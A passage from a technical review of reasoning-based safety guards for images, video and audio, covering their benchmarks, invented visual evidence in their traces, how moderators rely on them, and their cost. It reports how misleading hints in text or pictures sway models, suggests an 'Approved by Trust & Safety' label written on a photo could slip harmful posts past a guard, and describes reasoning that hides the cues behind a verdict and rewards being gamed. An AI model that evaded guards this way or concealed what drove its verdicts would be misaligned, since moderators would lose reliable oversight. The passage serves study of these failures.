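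GuardReasoner-VL's headline result is a 19.27-point lead in average F1 over the runner-up, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. But that model had no guard training, and it came second because guards that read only text scored zero on every set with images. In a more useful comparison, a version trained with reasoning traces outscored one trained on the same samples without them, and Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps.

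Cui and colleagues focused on harm that arises from combining text and images. They used GPT-4o to create harmful scenarios and split each one into a text and a picture description that were harmless separately. They generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion, and people checked and corrected the results. Together with examples from older datasets, this produced 2,100 harmful text-image pairs.

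GPT-4o wrote the reasoning in ShieldVLM's training data. It was given the correct label and examined the text and picture separately before considering them together. The researchers fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on 4,238 examples, half of them safe. For comparison, they also trained the same base model to give only the verdict. The table shows average accuracy over posts, prompts and dialogues. The two general models had no such training and were only instructed to reason first or to answer directly.

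| | ShieldVLM | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the combination, with reasoning | 85.01% | 73.06% | 77.52% |
| Harm in the combination, verdict only | 84.21% | 70.20% | 73.90% |
| Explicit harm, with reasoning | 89.21% | 86.35% | 86.52% |
| Explicit harm, verdict only | 83.67% | 85.55% | 84.17% |

Reasoning helped the two general models more when the harm lay in the combination of image and text than when it was explicit, as one would expect. For ShieldVLM, it helped more with explicit harm, adding 5.5 points compared with only 0.8 on combinations. The explicit examples come from datasets that ShieldVLM was not trained on, so this fits the evidence from text that reasoning helps most with unfamiliar content.

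Cui and colleagues suspect that the verdict-only version learned superficial patterns in their data. One such pattern may be where the pictures came from. Nearly all the pictures in the harmful posts were generated with Stable Diffusion, while the safe posts used in training came from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs. A guard could therefore do well by telling generated pictures from real ones, so the gain of 0.8 points may understate how much reasoning helps with combined harm.

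### Adding video and sound

OmniGuard handles text, images, video and audio. Zhu and colleagues built it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts all four, on more than 210,000 samples. Larger models, given the correct labels, wrote the critiques used for training. Like ThinkGuard, which shares several of its developers, OmniGuard gives its verdict before its critique, so it is a direct guard that adds an explanation.

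Training on critiques still improved the model's verdicts. Compared with training on labels alone, it raised F1 by 1.5 points on text, 1.2 on images, 1.6 on video and 2.1 on audio. The version trained on critiques also did better than the untrained model on all three test sets that combine text with another kind of input, while the label-only version did worse than the untrained model on two of them. However, Zhu and colleagues report only accuracy for these sets, as they do for sets that contain only unsafe items. A guard that simply flagged more would score higher on an all-unsafe set.

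In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard that reasons before it classifies the same four kinds of input. They first trained it on 181,000 samples with reasoning traces from larger models, which again had access to the labels. Another model checked the traces over three rounds, and faulty ones were revised. They then applied reinforcement learning on samples that the guard classified correctly only some of the time. This stage raised F1 on prompts from 85.35% to 86.39% in the seven-billion-parameter version. They didn't train a version without traces, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning helped.

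The table shows average F1 for the seven-billion-parameter versions, on prompts for the two reasoning guards. Each team chose its own test sets.

| | Text | Images | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL | 79.9% | 70.8% alone, 85.6% with text | – | – |
| OmniGuard | 77.2% | 74.9% | 81.4% | 65.8% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | 82.0% | 92.4% | 81.2% | 86.0% |

GuardReasoner-Omni's score on images is exceptional, and GuardReasoner-VL scored only 76.1% on the same tests. But four of the five image test sets come from collections that also supplied GuardReasoner-Omni's training data, so much of its lead may come from having trained on similar examples.

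### ResponseGuard, a direct guard for images

Na built ResponseGuard to test whether a guard that reads images needs to reason. It is a direct guard with two billion parameters, trained on GuardReasoner-VL's samples without their reasoning traces. It is built on an embedding model, which condenses its input into a single vector instead of generating text. Na froze the vision encoder and trained adapters on the rest of the model.

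ResponseGuard reads the prompt, the reply and any image and produces a vector h. It compares h with two learned reference vectors for safe content and four for harmful content. For each class c, which is either safe or harmful, the score is

z_c = log[(1/K_c) Σ_k exp(cos(h, r_k) ÷ 0.2)]

Here r_k is a reference vector, K_c is the number of them in the class, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The probability of harm is

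p = σ(z_harm − z_safe)

Each score gives the most weight to the closest matches, so content can get a high probability even if it resembles only one kind of harm.

The table compares ResponseGuard's F1 scores with those of the three-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL and its Eco version, which produces shorter reasoning traces. HarmImageTest contains only images, and SPA-VL pairs images with text.

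| | ResponseGuard | GuardReasoner-VL | GuardReasoner-VL Eco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies, text only | 79.71% | 78.83% | 79.31% |
| Replies, SPA-VL | 71.60% | 71.19% | 72.01% |
| Replies, all | 77.31% | 76.56% | 77.14% |
| Prompts, text only | 77.76% | 78.74% | 78.43% |
| Prompts, HarmImageTest | 65.52% | 70.93% | 66.79% |
| Prompts, SPA-VL | 82.41% | 86.47% | 85.82% |
| Prompts, all | 75.91% | 78.71% | 77.39% |

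ResponseGuard scores slightly higher on replies than the model it is compared with, but the seven-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL scores slightly higher than both, at 77.58%. Including replies to questions about images barely changes the comparison, probably because the harm in a reply is usually stated in its text.

GuardReasoner-VL leads by 2.8 points on prompts. Na attributes most of the gap to two sets described as image-only, but only HarmImageTest fits that description. When the sets are weighted by size, HarmImageTest accounts for 1.3 points of the gap, SPA-VL for 1.0 and the text sets for 0.5.

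Reasoning may not be the cause of this gap, because the two guards also have different base models. Na trained SmolGuard, another two-billion-parameter direct guard, on the same data but with a different base model, and it scored 60.23% on HarmImageTest. That is 5.3 points below ResponseGuard, close to the 5.4-point gap between ResponseGuard and GuardReasoner-VL.

### Shorter traces and worse verdicts on images

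The Eco version allows a closer comparison, because it has the same base and training data as the ordinary GuardReasoner-VL and differs only in the reward. For both versions, the reward is

ρ = (s − 1) ÷ min(ℓ, β)²

where s is the share of the guard's verdicts that are correct, and ℓ is the length of the trace on a scale from 0 to 1. When every verdict is correct, the reward is zero whatever the length. When a verdict is wrong, a longer trace reduces the penalty, until ℓ reaches β. The ordinary version has β = 1 and the Eco version has β = 1/6, so it has less reason to write at length.

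The Eco traces are only 12% to 14% shorter on average. On text prompts, F1 fell by 0.3 points in the smaller model and 0.1 in the larger, but on HarmImageTest it fell by 4.1 and 6.0 points. The larger Eco guard scored 64.84% on HarmImageTest, slightly below ResponseGuard.

This suggests that the reasoning trace helps more on images than on text, perhaps because the guard needs the extra words to describe the image. The evidence is limited, since Liu and colleagues report only one Eco guard of each size, and the changed reward may have affected more than the trace's length. But it is still a better test of the trace than a comparison between guards built on different base models.

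### Does the guard ignore the picture?

Na also measured attention in the three-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL, the guard whose scores are nearly always 0 or 1. At each step, a language model gives every token it has read an attention weight, which controls how much information it takes from that token, and the weights add up to 1. When GuardReasoner-VL gives its verdict, image tokens receive about 6% of its attention, compared with the 47% they would receive if every token had equal weight.

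Some information about the images seems to reach the guard's verdict, though less than for text. On HarmImageTest the user supplies no text, so a guard that ignored the picture would have nothing to judge. The guard's F1 of 70.93% there isn't enough to show that it uses the picture, because if half the set were harmful, flagging every item would score 66.7%. Na's probe of the guard's internal state at the verdict is more informative. It separated harmful from harmless items with an AUROC of 0.909 on text and 0.750 on images.

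The low attention could also mean that the guard has already described the image in its trace. If the trace for Dana's case includes "The photo shows a bedroom window at night, taken from the street", the guard can use that sentence to reach its verdict. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that describe images. When they wrote their answers, less than 4% of their attention was on the image and most was on their reasoning. Models that made more false claims about images in their reasoning also made more in their answers. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) likewise found that reasoning without such errors almost always led to answers without them. These findings fit the idea that the answer relies on the description, but a model that misreads images could also make the same mistakes independently in its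 reasoning and its answer.

Low attention is also weak evidence that an input doesn't matter. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.001) between how concentrated a model's attention was and whether its answer was correct. Yet masking the 30% of image patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points. High attention can mislead too. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that models often attend to the right part of an image but fail to use it in their answer.

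Swapping the picture would give a clearer result. Let p(v, r) be the probability of "harmful" for picture v and trace r, with the user's text unchanged. Let v₀ be a harmless replacement, such as a sunset, and r₀ the trace that the guard writes for it. Then

p(v, r) − p(v₀, r₀) = [p(v, r) − p(v₀, r)] + [p(v₀, r) − p(v₀, r₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the image while keeping the trace fixed, so it measures the image's direct effect on the verdict. The second is the effect of then changing the trace. Attention at the verdict relates only to the first bracket. A guard could have a first bracket near zero and still depend heavily on the image through the trace's description of it.

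Na resampled the traces rather than swapping pictures. Pairs of traces gave different verdicts on 7.8% of items with images, compared with 2.5% of text items. As with the Eco guards, the trace seems to matter more when there is a picture. Two traces may therefore describe the same picture differently, with only one leading to a "harmful" verdict.

### The frozen-encoder explanation

Na suspects that vision limits both guards more than reasoning does, because their frozen encoders capture images imprecisely. ResponseGuard's errors fit this explanation. Its average precision falls from 81.7% on text to 67.7% on images, while recall falls only from 87.1% to 81.9%, so it wrongly flags many harmless images.

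Na presents this as a hypothesis and did not test it by training the encoder. Adding a trainable visual component to ResponseGuard did not change its overall score. Na takes this as a sign that the guard needs a stronger encoder, but it could also mean the encoder isn't the main problem. HarmImageTest includes hateful memes, whose labels people may dispute, and disputed labels would also lower precision.

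Even if the hypothesis is correct, it explains only why both guards do worse on images than on text. A shared limit can't explain why GuardReasoner-VL does better than ResponseGuard on images. The guards may not share the limit, either, because Liu and colleagues say they fine-tuned all of their model's parameters, which may have included the encoder. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train the same base model with and without traces, each time with the encoder frozen and again with it trainable.

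### When a cue in the text conflicts with the picture

Studies of general vision-language models offer more direct evidence of a bias towards text. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, used mathematics problems in which the picture contained the whole question. They kept the problems that a model usually solved, then added a misleading hint as text, such as "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is B." They measured the hint's effect as

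TE = P(hinted answer | hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint)

with ten answers per problem for each probability. Three of the four kinds of hint consistently led the models to choose the wrong answer more often, although the picture contained everything they needed.

But this shows that models follow hints, not that they prefer text. When the team put the hints inside the picture, most had about the same effect. One subtle hint, disguised as a line of debugging output, worked reliably only in the picture. Someone trying to get a harmful post past a guard might therefore do as well or better by writing "Approved by Trust & Safety" on the photograph itself.

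*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports a stronger bias towards text. Small changes to a question's wording or format greatly affected some large commercial models, and the paper concludes that many answers depend more on such patterns in the text than on the image.

Longer reasoning may make this worse, because the model has to divide its attention between the image and every word it writes. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) reports that reasoning models are less accurate on general visual tests and make more false claims about images than non-reasoning models do, and that they focus less on the image as their reasoning gets longer. *Seeing Through the Chain* also found that reasoning models attend less to images than the models they came from.

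The Eco guards' results are evidence against this, since they did worse on images when they wrote less. GuardReasoner-VL's traces average only about 210 tokens, and a description of that length might help where a much longer one would hurt. The effect also varies between models. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues measured how often reasoning corrected a wrong first answer, minus how often it made a right one wrong. For reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL, this gain was largest when the text stated the whole problem and smallest when the picture contained the whole problem. For reasoning versions of another model family, InternVL3.5, it was slightly larger on problems that relied more on the picture.

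### Which cues the models admit to

A moderator who reads a reasoning trace is more likely to learn about a cue in the text than about one in the picture. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked models which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. They added cues that pointed to an answer, in the text (a hint or asterisks beside an option) or in the picture (a written hint or a thicker box around one object). When a cue changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it as a factor.

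Models trained by reinforcement learning reported being influenced by text cues more often than by picture cues, and almost never mentioned the thickness of a box. Ordinary models and those trained only to imitate reasoning hardly ever reported being influenced by any cue. ShieldVLM was trained only by imitation, while GuardReasoner-VL was also trained by reinforcement learning, so one might expect GuardReasoner-VL to report such influences somewhat more often.

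Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when using it seems reasonable. This may explain the difference better than whether the cue is in an image. In two tasks with visual cues, the models often mentioned relying on the background to classify birds as land or water birds, but never mentioned relying on gender to judge whether people in photographs had blond hair, though it affected their answers.

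*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested a text cue and a picture cue together. One of the models tested was the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the base of ShieldVLM and the larger GuardReasoner-VL. The researchers asked it about the colours of polygons and marked a wrong answer in the image. In some cases, they also added a text hint for the same answer. The table covers 50 questions that the model answered correctly without any cue.

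| | Mark in the image | Mark in the image and text hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the suggested wrong answer | 44 | 49 |
| Did so without mentioning any cue | 40 | 6 |

The mark alone misled the model on 44 questions, so the model was using the image. When the text hint was added, the model gave 49 wrong answers, and its explanations mentioned only the hint in 35 cases, only the mark in three, both in five and neither in six. The explanations made the text look like the main influence, even though the mark alone had misled the model almost as often. This may be partly because a text hint is easier to put into words than a mark.

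On a second task, which used photographs with recoloured objects, the text seems to have had much more influence. The same model chose the suggested wrong answer on 19 of 68 questions with the mark alone and on 57 with both cues. The balance between text and image therefore depends on the task and on how conspicuous each cue is. Rahimiakbar and colleagues also found that asking for visual evidence first did not consistently make models harder to mislead. On the recoloured photographs, this request raised the model's rate of wrong answers from 83.1% to 95.4%.

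### Words and tone in audio

Sound raises a similar problem, because a recording contains both words and a tone of voice. "Sleep well, Dana" can be kind or menacing depending on the tone. GuardReasoner-Omni's developers argue that a guard should hear the recording itself, since a transcript loses background sounds and any hostility or urgency in the voice.

Their results leave it unclear how much the guard gains from these. The seven-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 99.95% on Jailbreak-AudioBench, a set of spoken attacks, but 45.43% on MuTox, a set of recorded speech labelled for toxicity. OmniGuard has a similar gap, scoring 87.8% on WildGuard's test prompts, read aloud by a speech synthesiser, and 43.7% on MuTox. Both guards detect harm well in written requests converted to speech, but much less well in ordinary recordings.

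Knowledge from text helps with synthetic speech. When Zhu and colleagues left text out of OmniGuard's training data, its score on the spoken WildGuard prompts fell. The low MuTox scores may mean that the guards miss tone of voice, but MuTox may also be harder to label or contain fewer toxic items. A direct test would be to give the same guard each recording and its transcript separately, then compare the verdicts on sentences whose meaning depends on tone of voice.

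## Invented evidence and wrong reasons in multimodal verdicts

Suppose a guard flags the photograph of Dana's window and produces this reasoning trace: "A lit bedroom window at night. A man stands beside a red car in the street below. With the words 'Sleep well, Dana', this is a threat." The verdict is right, but the car is grey and there is no man. A test that scores only the verdict would count this output as correct, and a moderator who relied on the trace might ask the police to look for a man who doesn't exist.

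In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often reasoning traces contain invented visual evidence like this. They also measured a second error, in which the trace describes the picture correctly but gives the wrong reason for the verdict.

### Measuring invented evidence

A language model picks out the parts of the trace that describe the picture and splits them into single facts. A vision-language model then receives the picture with each fact and answers whether the picture supports it. Let s(e_i, I) be 1 if the answer for fact e_i and image I is yes, and 0 if it is no. A trace with n facts has a visual evidence score of

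VES = (1/n) Σ_i s(e_i, I)

The trace about Dana contains about six claims: there is a lit window, it is night, there is a car, the car is red, there is a man, and he is beside the car. The picture supports the first three, so the score is 50%.

### Measuring wrong reasons

The second measure compares the reason in the trace with the reason annotated in the dataset, such as whether a meme targets an individual or a community. Wang and colleagues apply it only to traces without invented facts. Let y be the correct label and ŷ the verdict, with 1 for harmful and 0 for unharmful. Let a* be the annotated reason and â the reason a language model finds in the trace, with â = ∅ if the trace gives no reason for harm.

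| Error | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-flagging | y = 0, ŷ = 1, â ≠ ∅ | Dana posts her sold-out shelves with the words "We killed it today". The guard flags this as a confession to violence. |
| Under-flagging | y = 1, ŷ = 0, â = ∅ | The guard notes that a stranger photographed Dana's bedroom at night, but calls the message a friendly goodnight and allows it. |
| Wrong target | y = 1, ŷ = 1, â ≠ a* | The guard flags the photograph of Dana's window as a threat to the whole street. |

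The safety attribution score subtracts the average of the three error rates from 1:

SAS = 1 − (over-flagging + under-flagging + wrong target) ÷ 3

If the rates were 5%, 10% and 45%, the score would be 80%, although the guard named the wrong target nearly half the time.

Over-flagging and under-flagging both require a wrong verdict, so they partly overlap with accuracy. Only the third error concerns right verdicts with wrong reasons. The judging model's instructions are also narrower than the definitions. The model is instructed to count over-flagging only if no reasonable reader could accept the harmful reading, and under-flagging only if the trace identifies something clearly harmful and then explains it away. A guard that overlooks the harm entirely is therefore not counted as under-flagging. ZoomEye, one of the methods in the study, had a perfect under-flagging score on all four test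 sets with one base model, although only 45% to 52% of its verdicts were correct.

### More accurate verdicts, fewer supported facts

The four test sets contain memes and other posts that combine pictures with text. Harm-C is about Covid-19, Harm-P about American politics, MAMI about misogyny, and PrideMM about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement. Wang and colleagues compared eight elaborate methods with a baseline of plain reasoning, in which a model describes the picture, reasons about it and gives a verdict. Three of the eight methods add steps in text, such as retrieving similar memes or staging a debate between two copies of the model. The other five let the model inspect parts of the picture, usually by cropping it. All five base models are general models from the Qwen family, and the study doesn't include guards such as ShieldVLM or GuardReasoner-VL.

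The table shows some of the results on Harm-C.

| | Accuracy | Facts supported | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, plain reasoning | 60.5% | 69.1% | 87.5% |
| With U-CoT+ (text steps) | 72.6% | 59.1% | 87.3% |
| With MIND (text steps) | 68.6% | 55.6% | 82.9% |
| With DeepEyes (image tools) | 75.4% | 66.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, plain reasoning | 66.4% | 73.3% | 80.7% |
| With Thyme (image tools) | 78.9% | 71.4% | 79.9% |

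DeepEyes raises accuracy by 14.9 points while lowering the share of supported facts by 3.1 points. The results list it under the 32-billion-parameter model, but the appendix describes training it from the 7-billion-parameter model. Compared with the smaller model's plain reasoning, its accuracy is still nine points higher, and its share of supported facts is 7.3 points lower.

Across the two Qwen2.5 models, the added methods beat plain reasoning on accuracy in 47 of 56 comparisons, but the share of supported facts fell in 41 of those 47. Many of the drops were only a point or two, but U-CoT+ and MIND lost about ten points or more in most of their comparisons on the larger model. U-CoT+ starts by writing a detailed description of the meme, which may lead it to make claims that are more likely to be wrong than those of a model that mentions only the obvious.

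Wrong targets are also common. On PrideMM, Qwen3-VL-8B with plain reasoning identified the wrong target for about 45% of the harmful posts it had flagged correctly. The test itself may explain part of this, because PrideMM labels a meme's stance towards the movement, while the judge's published instructions are to identify whom the meme targets.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that models are more prone to invent harm than to explain it away. Their results for three newer base models only weakly support this. With plain reasoning, over-flagging was a worse problem than under-flagging in seven of 12 comparisons, but under-flagging was worse for all three models on MAMI.

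### How far to trust the fact-checker

Every score in the study depends on a model's judgment, and Wang and colleagues report no comparison with human judgments. The fact-checker, Qwen3-VL-32B, belongs to the same family as the models it checks, so it may share some of their mistakes and accept false claims.

It can also count true statements as invented. One published example is a still from the television comedy *Red Dwarf*. The trace includes the correct statement that Chris Barrie plays the character Rimmer, but this counts as invented because the picture contains no actor credit. Understanding a meme often depends on knowing who is in it, so a guard that supplies this knowledge may score lower for doing so. In another example, the team says that the picture's resolution is too low to read it word for word, and follows the fact-checker's answer.

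People still need to check annotations when models agree on them. Gu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Recognition to Reasoning*, built a collection of 43,223 memes with written reasoning. GPT-4o drafted the annotations and two other models checked them. Human experts then reviewed the annotations on which the models agreed and found errors in 16%.

The visual evidence scores are therefore rough, and small differences between methods may mean little. Even so, the published examples include clear mistakes, such as a trace that describes a film still of the villain Thanos as a scene from a video game.

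### Where the errors gather

Claims that something is in the picture are wrong less often than claims about its colour, how many there are, or how it relates to other things. Such details can decide whether a post is harmful. In Dana's case, it matters a great deal whether someone took the photograph from the street or from inside the room.

Cropping tools should help models with details by letting them enlarge unclear parts of an image. Wang and colleagues studied how models use DyFo, a method that offers cropping, rotation and text recognition. By their generous definition, a crop was focused if it covered less than 85% of the image. The table shows the results on MAMI, including the change in supported facts compared with plain reasoning.

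| | Posts where the model used a tool | Posts with a focused crop | Change in supported facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.0% | 13.2% | −2.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 42.7% | 18.0% | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.6% | 24.8% | −2.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.4% | 40.5% | −4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 1.5% | +0.1 |

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to this infrequent and coarse inspection. But the model that used the tools most had the largest drop in supported facts, and the one that hardly used them had no drop. On Harm-P and PrideMM, however, supported facts fell for every model, with no clear relation to tool use. More cropping alone seems unlikely to fix the problem.

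### Rewarding supported facts

Wang and colleagues propose a reward that, unlike RSafe's, depends on what the trace claims. Their method, tool-contrastive grounding reinforcement learning (TCG-RL), gives credit for the right format, the right verdict and a high visual evidence score. It then adds a bonus or penalty based on a comparison:

Δ = F(τ) − F_ref

bonus = +λ if Δ > ε, −λ if Δ < −ε, and 0 otherwise

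F(τ) is the visual evidence score of the new trace. F_ref is the score of a trace that the original model wrote about the same post without tools. The margin ε prevents tiny differences from counting, and λ sets the size of the bonus.

The table averages the results over the four test sets. All five rows use Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| | Accuracy | Facts supported | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 63.7% | 76.7% | 76.5% |
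| Ordinary GRPO | 70.4% | 75.4% | 74.6% |
| Thyme | 74.2% | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| TCG-RL without the bonus | 72.3% | 86.7% | 79.9% |
| TCG-RL | 74.4% | 96.3% | 81.0% |

Ordinary GRPO made verdicts more accurate without making the evidence more reliable, while TCG-RL improved both. However, TCG-RL's reward uses the same score as the evaluation, computed with the same kind of automated fact-checking. A guard can raise that score by describing pictures better, by learning which statements the fact-checker accepts, or by saying less about the picture. The bonus also goes to any trace that beats the reference, whether or not the guard used a tool.

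One of the team's own examples suggests that the guard's traces sometimes leave out important details. A meme shows a man with a bottle of bleach and the words "Sir...it's time for your medicine" and "I hear it kills the virus". Thyme mistook the bleach for cough drops and allowed the meme. TCG-RL correctly flagged it, but its trace mentions only "a political figure and a product". The trace avoids Thyme's error but omits the bleach, which is what makes the meme dangerous.

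### Meme detectors that learn to reason

Research on hateful memes has had the same dispute over accuracy as research on text guards. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *ExPO-HM* that earlier detectors that explained a meme before classifying it did worse than models fine-tuned on labels alone, and that ordinary GRPO didn't close the gap. The explanations often failed to identify the meme's target or the type of attack.

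Their own detector, ExPO-HM, first learns to apply a written policy manual with detailed categories of attack and target. It then practises with reinforcement learning, on the detailed categories alone for the first half of training and on a mix of these and simple hateful-or-not labels for the second. An additional reward depends on the entropy of the verdict y after the trace r about content x:

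H(y | x, r) = −Σ_y P(y | x, r) log P(y | x, r)

This measure of uncertainty is zero when the detector is certain. The reward favours certainty when the verdict is right and uncertainty when it is wrong. Mei and colleagues describe ExPO-HM as the first detector of this kind to beat direct detection. Training on detailed categories encourages the detector to name the right target, but neither reward depends on whether the detector describes the picture correctly.

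Gu and colleagues also found that training on reasoning improved accuracy. Their detector, MemeGuard, reached 87.4% when they trained it on reasoning and labels, compared with 85.0% when the later stages of training used labels alone. Most of the improvement came from catching more harmful memes, as recall rose from 82.0% to 87.5%. They assessed the reasoning by measuring how closely its wording matched the reference text. A trace that replaced bleach with cough drops would still match nearly every word. As with TCG-RL, the training reward includes the same kind of score, so a high result partly shows that the training worked as intended.

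Rewards can also lead models to reason less. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reports that during GRPO training on memes, outputs quickly became shorter while the reward kept rising, a shortcut that didn't reflect better reasoning. Adding a separate reward for the thinking part of the output made training more stable.

Human ratings are rarer. *Demystifying Hateful Content* (Hee and Lee, 2025) introduces IntMeme, which has a vision-language model write an interpretation of a meme and then classifies the two together. On Facebook's hateful memes dataset, this raised AUROC from 78.5% to 81.5%. Three students rated the accuracy of the interpretations for 150 hateful memes, giving an average of only 3.21 out of 5. Common faults were misidentified objects and jokes taken literally.

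In one of Hee and Lee's cases, a meme pairs a crowd waving rainbow flags with a caption about seeing "so many mentally ill people" on a street. The interpretation describes it as a comment on how common mental illness is and misses the attack on LGBTQ+ people, but IntMeme still classified the meme correctly. When they estimated how much each word of the interpretation contributed, "mentally" and "ill" were among the most important, so the misreading seems to have helped produce the correct verdict.

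### What a wrong reason does to a moderator

A fluent argument can change people's judgments even when it supports the wrong side. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 argue both sides for each of 100 tweets, once that the tweet was hateful and once that it wasn't. They recruited 2,400 people in the United States to rate the tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). Some people saw no explanation, some saw one side and some saw both.

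| | No explanation | Argument that it is hateful | Argument that it is not | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets labelled not hateful | 3.16 | 3.64 | 2.73 | 3.14 |
| Tweets labelled hateful | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.57 | 3.97 |

They estimate that the explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of tweets. This is probably too high, because they counted any difference from the majority of three other raters, who had seen no explanation, as a misclassification. Two groups of three would disagree on some tweets even without explanations. The shifts in the average ratings are better evidence.

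Seeing both sides barely changed the averages. Step-by-step arguments for both sides misled people least, but they averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 raters didn't scroll to the end.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with 450 people in Germany who had to choose which law an illegal post broke. Some saw one suggested law with a short rationale, while others saw arguments for and against several laws.

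| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right law when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Chose the right law when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The difference when the AI was right could be due to chance, but the difference when it was wrong is too large for that. The benefit was greatest when the wrong suggestion was plausible and close to correct. The single suggestion was also highlighted on the screen, so the rationale may not have caused all of the harm.

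These results suggest that ARBITER's paired hypotheses could be useful for more than accuracy. A moderator could read the best case for each side before seeing the guard's verdict. A trace that gives the case for only one side is closer to the single suggestion.

Readers may also take contradictions in an explanation as a warning that the answer is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones, but that inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce their reliance on wrong answers. Training a guard to write more consistent traces, as ConsisGuard's developers did, could therefore remove that warning if the traces are still wrong.

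Experienced moderators may be harder to mislead. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 professional moderators at Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each. The moderators saw a third of the posts alone, a third with the general rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with the offending words highlighted and labelled. The highlights saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, while the general rules saved no time. In each third, 10% of the posts broke no rule. Another 10% broke a rule but, in the two thirds with explanations, came with a wrong one. The explanations didn't significantly change accuracy on either kind of post.

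These explanations were short labels written by people, not fluent arguments from a model. The moderators also had to decide only whether a post broke the policy, so if a moderator believed a wrong explanation of a hateful post, the answer would still have counted as correct.

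## The cost of reasoning, and when to spend it

Operators pay to generate every trace a reasoning guard writes, but moderators read only a few of them. Na measured how long guards take to reach a verdict on a single RTX A6000 graphics card. GuardReasoner-VL, a three-billion-parameter reasoning guard for text and images, generated about 238 tokens per verdict and took a median of 10.12 seconds. ResponseGuard, Na's two-billion-parameter direct guard, took 67.6 milliseconds, making it about 150 times faster. An image added a fixed 88 milliseconds.

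### Delay and computation

Na also estimates the difference in computation. Let n be the number of tokens in the input, T the number in the trace, and C(m) the arithmetic in one pass over m tokens. If the guard processed the whole text again for every token it wrote, then

reasoning cost ÷ direct cost = (T + 1) × C(n + T) ÷ C(n)

For a 512-token input and a 238-token trace, this comes to about 350. But language models don't normally reprocess the whole text for each new token. They store intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so each step only has to do the calculations for the new token. Na acknowledges that, with caching, each step takes less computation than the formula assumes.

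With caching, a model does roughly the same arithmetic for each token it reads or writes. For two guards of equal size, the ratio is then about

(n + T) ÷ n = (512 + 238) ÷ 512 ≈ 1.46

The reasoning trace adds about 46% to the computation, so a saving of a hundredfold or more applies to waiting time, not computation. GuardReasoner-VL is also 1.5 times the size of ResponseGuard, so it uses about 2.2 times as much computation in total. The increase also depends on the length of the input. The same trace adds only 12% after a 2,000-token conversation, but makes the total almost six times as large after a 50-token prompt.

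The delay is so much longer because the guard can read 512 input tokens in parallel but has to generate its trace one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. For each new token, the graphics card also has to fetch all the model's parameters from memory, and it spends most of its time on this rather than on arithmetic.

GuardReasoner-VL took about 43 milliseconds per token. An A6000 GPU can read the roughly six gigabytes of weights in a three-billion-parameter model in about eight milliseconds, so better software could probably cut the ten-second delay to two or three seconds. That is still a long time to add to the wait for the chatbot's response.

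An operator can process many messages together so that they share the time spent fetching the parameters. When Islam and colleagues ran ARBITER on 50 prompts at once, the average time per prompt fell from 9.82 seconds to 0.66. But the whole batch took about 33 seconds, so batching reduces the computing time used per verdict but doesn't return verdicts sooner.

Reasoning can raise the price of a verdict by a larger factor than it raises the computation if the provider charges more for output tokens than for input tokens. If output tokens were five times as expensive, an invented but plausible ratio, the 238-token trace would more than triple the price of a verdict on a 512-token input.

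### Checking a reply as the chatbot writes it

A fast guard can check a reply while the chatbot is still writing it. Each time the chatbot completes a sentence, ResponseGuard reads the user's prompt, any image and the reply so far. If the probability of harm reaches a threshold, the system stops the reply. For a 20-sentence reply, these checks take about 1.4 seconds in total, spread over the writing time. GuardReasoner-VL would need more than three minutes.

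At a threshold of 0.5, ResponseGuard stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. The median stop came only 7% of the way into the answer. Na attributes the early stops to harmful answers revealing their content in the first sentence or two. But ResponseGuard also receives the prompt, so it may often be reacting to a harmful request and the first sign that the chatbot will comply. Running it on the same answers with a harmless prompt in place of the original would help separate these explanations.

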